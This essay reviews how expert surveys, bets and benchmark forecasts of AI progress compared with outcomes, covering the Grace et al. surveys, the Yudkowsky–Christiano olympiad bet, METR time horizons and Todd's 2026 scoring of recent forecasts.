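*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated almost all the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) extended the survey to six conferences and journals in October 2023.

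| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Most participants estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. In the later surveys, both groups were asked to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

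Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 to 104 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupations group first had to consider four specific jobs and name one that might be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to obstacles. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

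In 2016, participants also estimated how long it would take before machines could do AI research, the participants' own job. The typical answer ranged from 80 years among those educated in Europe to 124 among those educated in North America. Yet the survey's overall forecast for machines that could do every task, including AI research, was only 45 years.

Two ways of asking the same question produced very different forecasts. In 2023, half of the participants gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put that year 17 years away. The others gave the chance that machines could do so by particular years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

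The published dates also hide much disagreement. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, which neither believes. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgment calls.

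The change between surveys is more informative than any single date because the wording stayed nearly the same. The forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average.

### How the task forecasts turned out

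The table shows nine of the narrower tasks. The last forecast comes from the 2023 survey and the others from 2016.

| Task | Expected | Achieved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 | Over 3 years late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | About 1 year early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | At least 1 year late |
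| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | At least 6 months late |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | By February 2023 | At least 1 year early |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | 5 years early |
| Turn a short video of a scene into one from a different angle | 2028 | By February 2023 | About 5 years early, or more |
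| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | Not by February 2023 | Too soon to tell |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years early |

The 2016 survey began less than two months after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so Grace and colleagues asked about a Go program with no more practice than a person. They estimated that Lee had played 50,000 games and AlphaGo 100 million. In 2014, Nick Bostrom had estimated that machines would pass humans at ordinary Go in about a decade, which was seven or eight years too late.

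The February 2023 verdicts come from Levermore (2023), who checked all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of trying. Levermore could not know what labs might have done, so he counted only public results.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* calls the poker program Pluribus's 2019 win over professionals decisive, but its lead was statistically uncertain. Pluribus also faced only five opponents at a time, while players in the World Series of Poker often face eight or nine. Levermore counted the poker milestone as met but not the Atari one. Katja Grace's *Atari early* counts Atari because DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human scores on all 57 standard games, most of which researchers had picked at random from a longer list.

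Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, close to the nine or so the researchers had expected by then. Progress was faster than expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics. He also calculated the forecasts' *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the researchers' 0.21 was better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

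A person who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. The researchers were right about the overall pace up to early 2023 but showed little skill in predicting which tasks AI would master first. Levermore's method may have understated their skill, though, because he rounded many of their probabilities down.

Levermore published his verdicts two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. The largest known forecasting error emerged later, in mathematics, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected such a result in 27 years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected it in about 2054, slightly later than the 2023 forecast.

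### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, debated the pace of AI progress. Both took the dangers of AI seriously. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* puts the probability of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8% for him and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. After AI models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, he confirmed he had lost the main bet. Those models did not solve the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

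Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% probability, and Christiano had given it 8%. If the bet was a fair test of their views, someone who had trusted both equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. Had no AI won gold, that person should have favored Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1. But neither had studied the question for long, and Christiano agreed with a reader that two to one was too strong.

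Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal was unlikely. Early traders in a prediction market on the same question did better, with prices that moved between 58% and 40%. The bet is therefore stronger evidence that well-informed people underestimated AI in mathematics than that Yudkowsky understands AI twice as well as Christiano.

### Yudkowsky on the Riemann hypothesis

In September 2021, two months before the olympiad debate, Yudkowsky commented on a document in which Richard Ngo expected AI systems to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many other white-collar jobs while still lacking human generality. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but he was not fine with the idea that an AI would first design tiny machines that protein-based factories could build. He called these "legitimately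 different orders of problem" because only the second gave a system a way to change the world.

Yudkowsky allowed for a proof but did not predict one. Still, his remark implies that even someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe need not take the November 2026 proof as a sign that the catastrophe is close. If a proof is about as likely to come decades before a catastrophe as shortly before one, it is weak evidence of how much time is left.

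Researchers had expected a proof like this around 2050, so its arrival in 2026 suggests that AI is improving much faster than they thought. Alexandr Wang argued in an essay that the proof also meant models could automate AI research. That claim needs separate evidence, because in Yudkowsky's view a system can be extremely good at mathematics without being good at things that give it power.

### Measuring tasks in human time

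Once AI systems score near the maximum on a benchmark, forecasters can no longer extrapolate from their scores. The nonprofit METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people. A model with a two-hour *50% time horizon* succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes three sets of tasks, which range from small computer operations to research on machine learning. METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

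chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success plotted against the logarithm of t is an S-shaped *logistic* curve. When t equals h, the chance is one half for any value of b.

Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The curve fits these results exactly with h at 8 hours and b at 1. It predicts a success rate of 1 / (1 + 1/8), or 89%, on one-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be two hours.

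The measured horizons have grown from seconds to hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, gives two seconds for GPT-2 from 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, both from early 2025. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4.9 hours in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. When Metavert checked METR's data on October 6, the last logged update was from May 8, so METR's figures did not cover the autumn's strongest models.

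METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that they have grown about tenfold a year since 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they devote to reinforcement learning.

The latest figures are also the least certain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that few tasks in the new set are too hard for the latest models. The longest tasks are also more likely to have estimated human times instead of measured ones. For Opus 4.5, the error range is 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so part of the apparent jump to 12 hours less than three months later could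 be noise.

A time horizon also depends on a human baseline. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts. If two people finish a task in four and nine hours and two others give up, METR counts it as a six-hour task. The paid testers may also have worked more slowly than someone who already knew the software, which would make the models' horizons look longer.

The tasks come mainly from software and research and are well suited to automatic scoring. A model with a 12-hour horizon on them might have a much shorter one in law or nursing. A 50% success rate is also too low for much real work, so the 80% horizon is a better guide to what a model can do without review. According to Todd, the 80% horizon had reached three hours by April 2026.

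### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project that began in June 2025 and regularly surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Todd was a member of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
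| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

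Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggested that expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well.

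The ranking is plausible but rests on limited evidence. Several of the questions overlap, since better models raise both benchmark scores and revenue. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress would also make any habitually optimistic group look skilled, and the same leaders might have come last in a slower period.

Company leaders' forecasts also look worse in a different sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and by August it had settled five. Only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. Prominent predictions are often extreme, so this sample probably makes forecasters look worse than they are.

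### Should forecasts of general superiority be shorter?

If researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late, their forecasts of when machines will surpass people at everything may also be too late. Christiano had said that an olympiad gold medal would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. This is a sensible way to use a milestone, because he chose the size of the change before he knew the result.

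The main objection is that test scores are easier to predict than effects on the world. A benchmark has fixed questions and past scores that forecasters can extrapolate from. Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misreading past scores, because a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Effects on the world also depend on laws, customers, competitors and skills that no test covers.

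Forecasts for 2025 support this objection. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the typical forecaster in an earlier survey was about right on benchmarks, but expected too little revenue and too much public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* adds that half of these forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks gives that date some support, but they were wrong about effects in both directions, so moving every date forward would not correct such forecasts. Most forecasters in Todd's review also correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment so far.

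The objection applies less to the Grace surveys, whose questions were about what machines could do, not how widely people would use them. Machines might be able to do every job long before employers or regulators allowed them to.

The larger problem for those surveys is the word "every", because the date depends on the last task machines master. Suppose researchers expect nine of ten necessary abilities in 2035 and the tenth in 2060. If the nine arrive ten years early, the expected date for all ten is still 2060. The error in forecasting mathematics is weak evidence about the tenth ability if that ability involves slow physical work or judgments that no computer can check.

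But the abilities may not be independent. If AI systems that are good at programming and mathematics can also do most AI research, they could speed up progress on the remaining abilities. Early success in those two fields is therefore better evidence of faster progress overall than early success at poker or Atari.

The record justifies earlier dates than the surveys gave, particularly for work that a computer can check. It does not justify moving the forecast for when machines will surpass humans at every task 24 years earlier, to 2023, to match the error in the mathematics forecast. Respondents' answers differed by 69 years or more depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations, so any correction starts from a very uncertain date.
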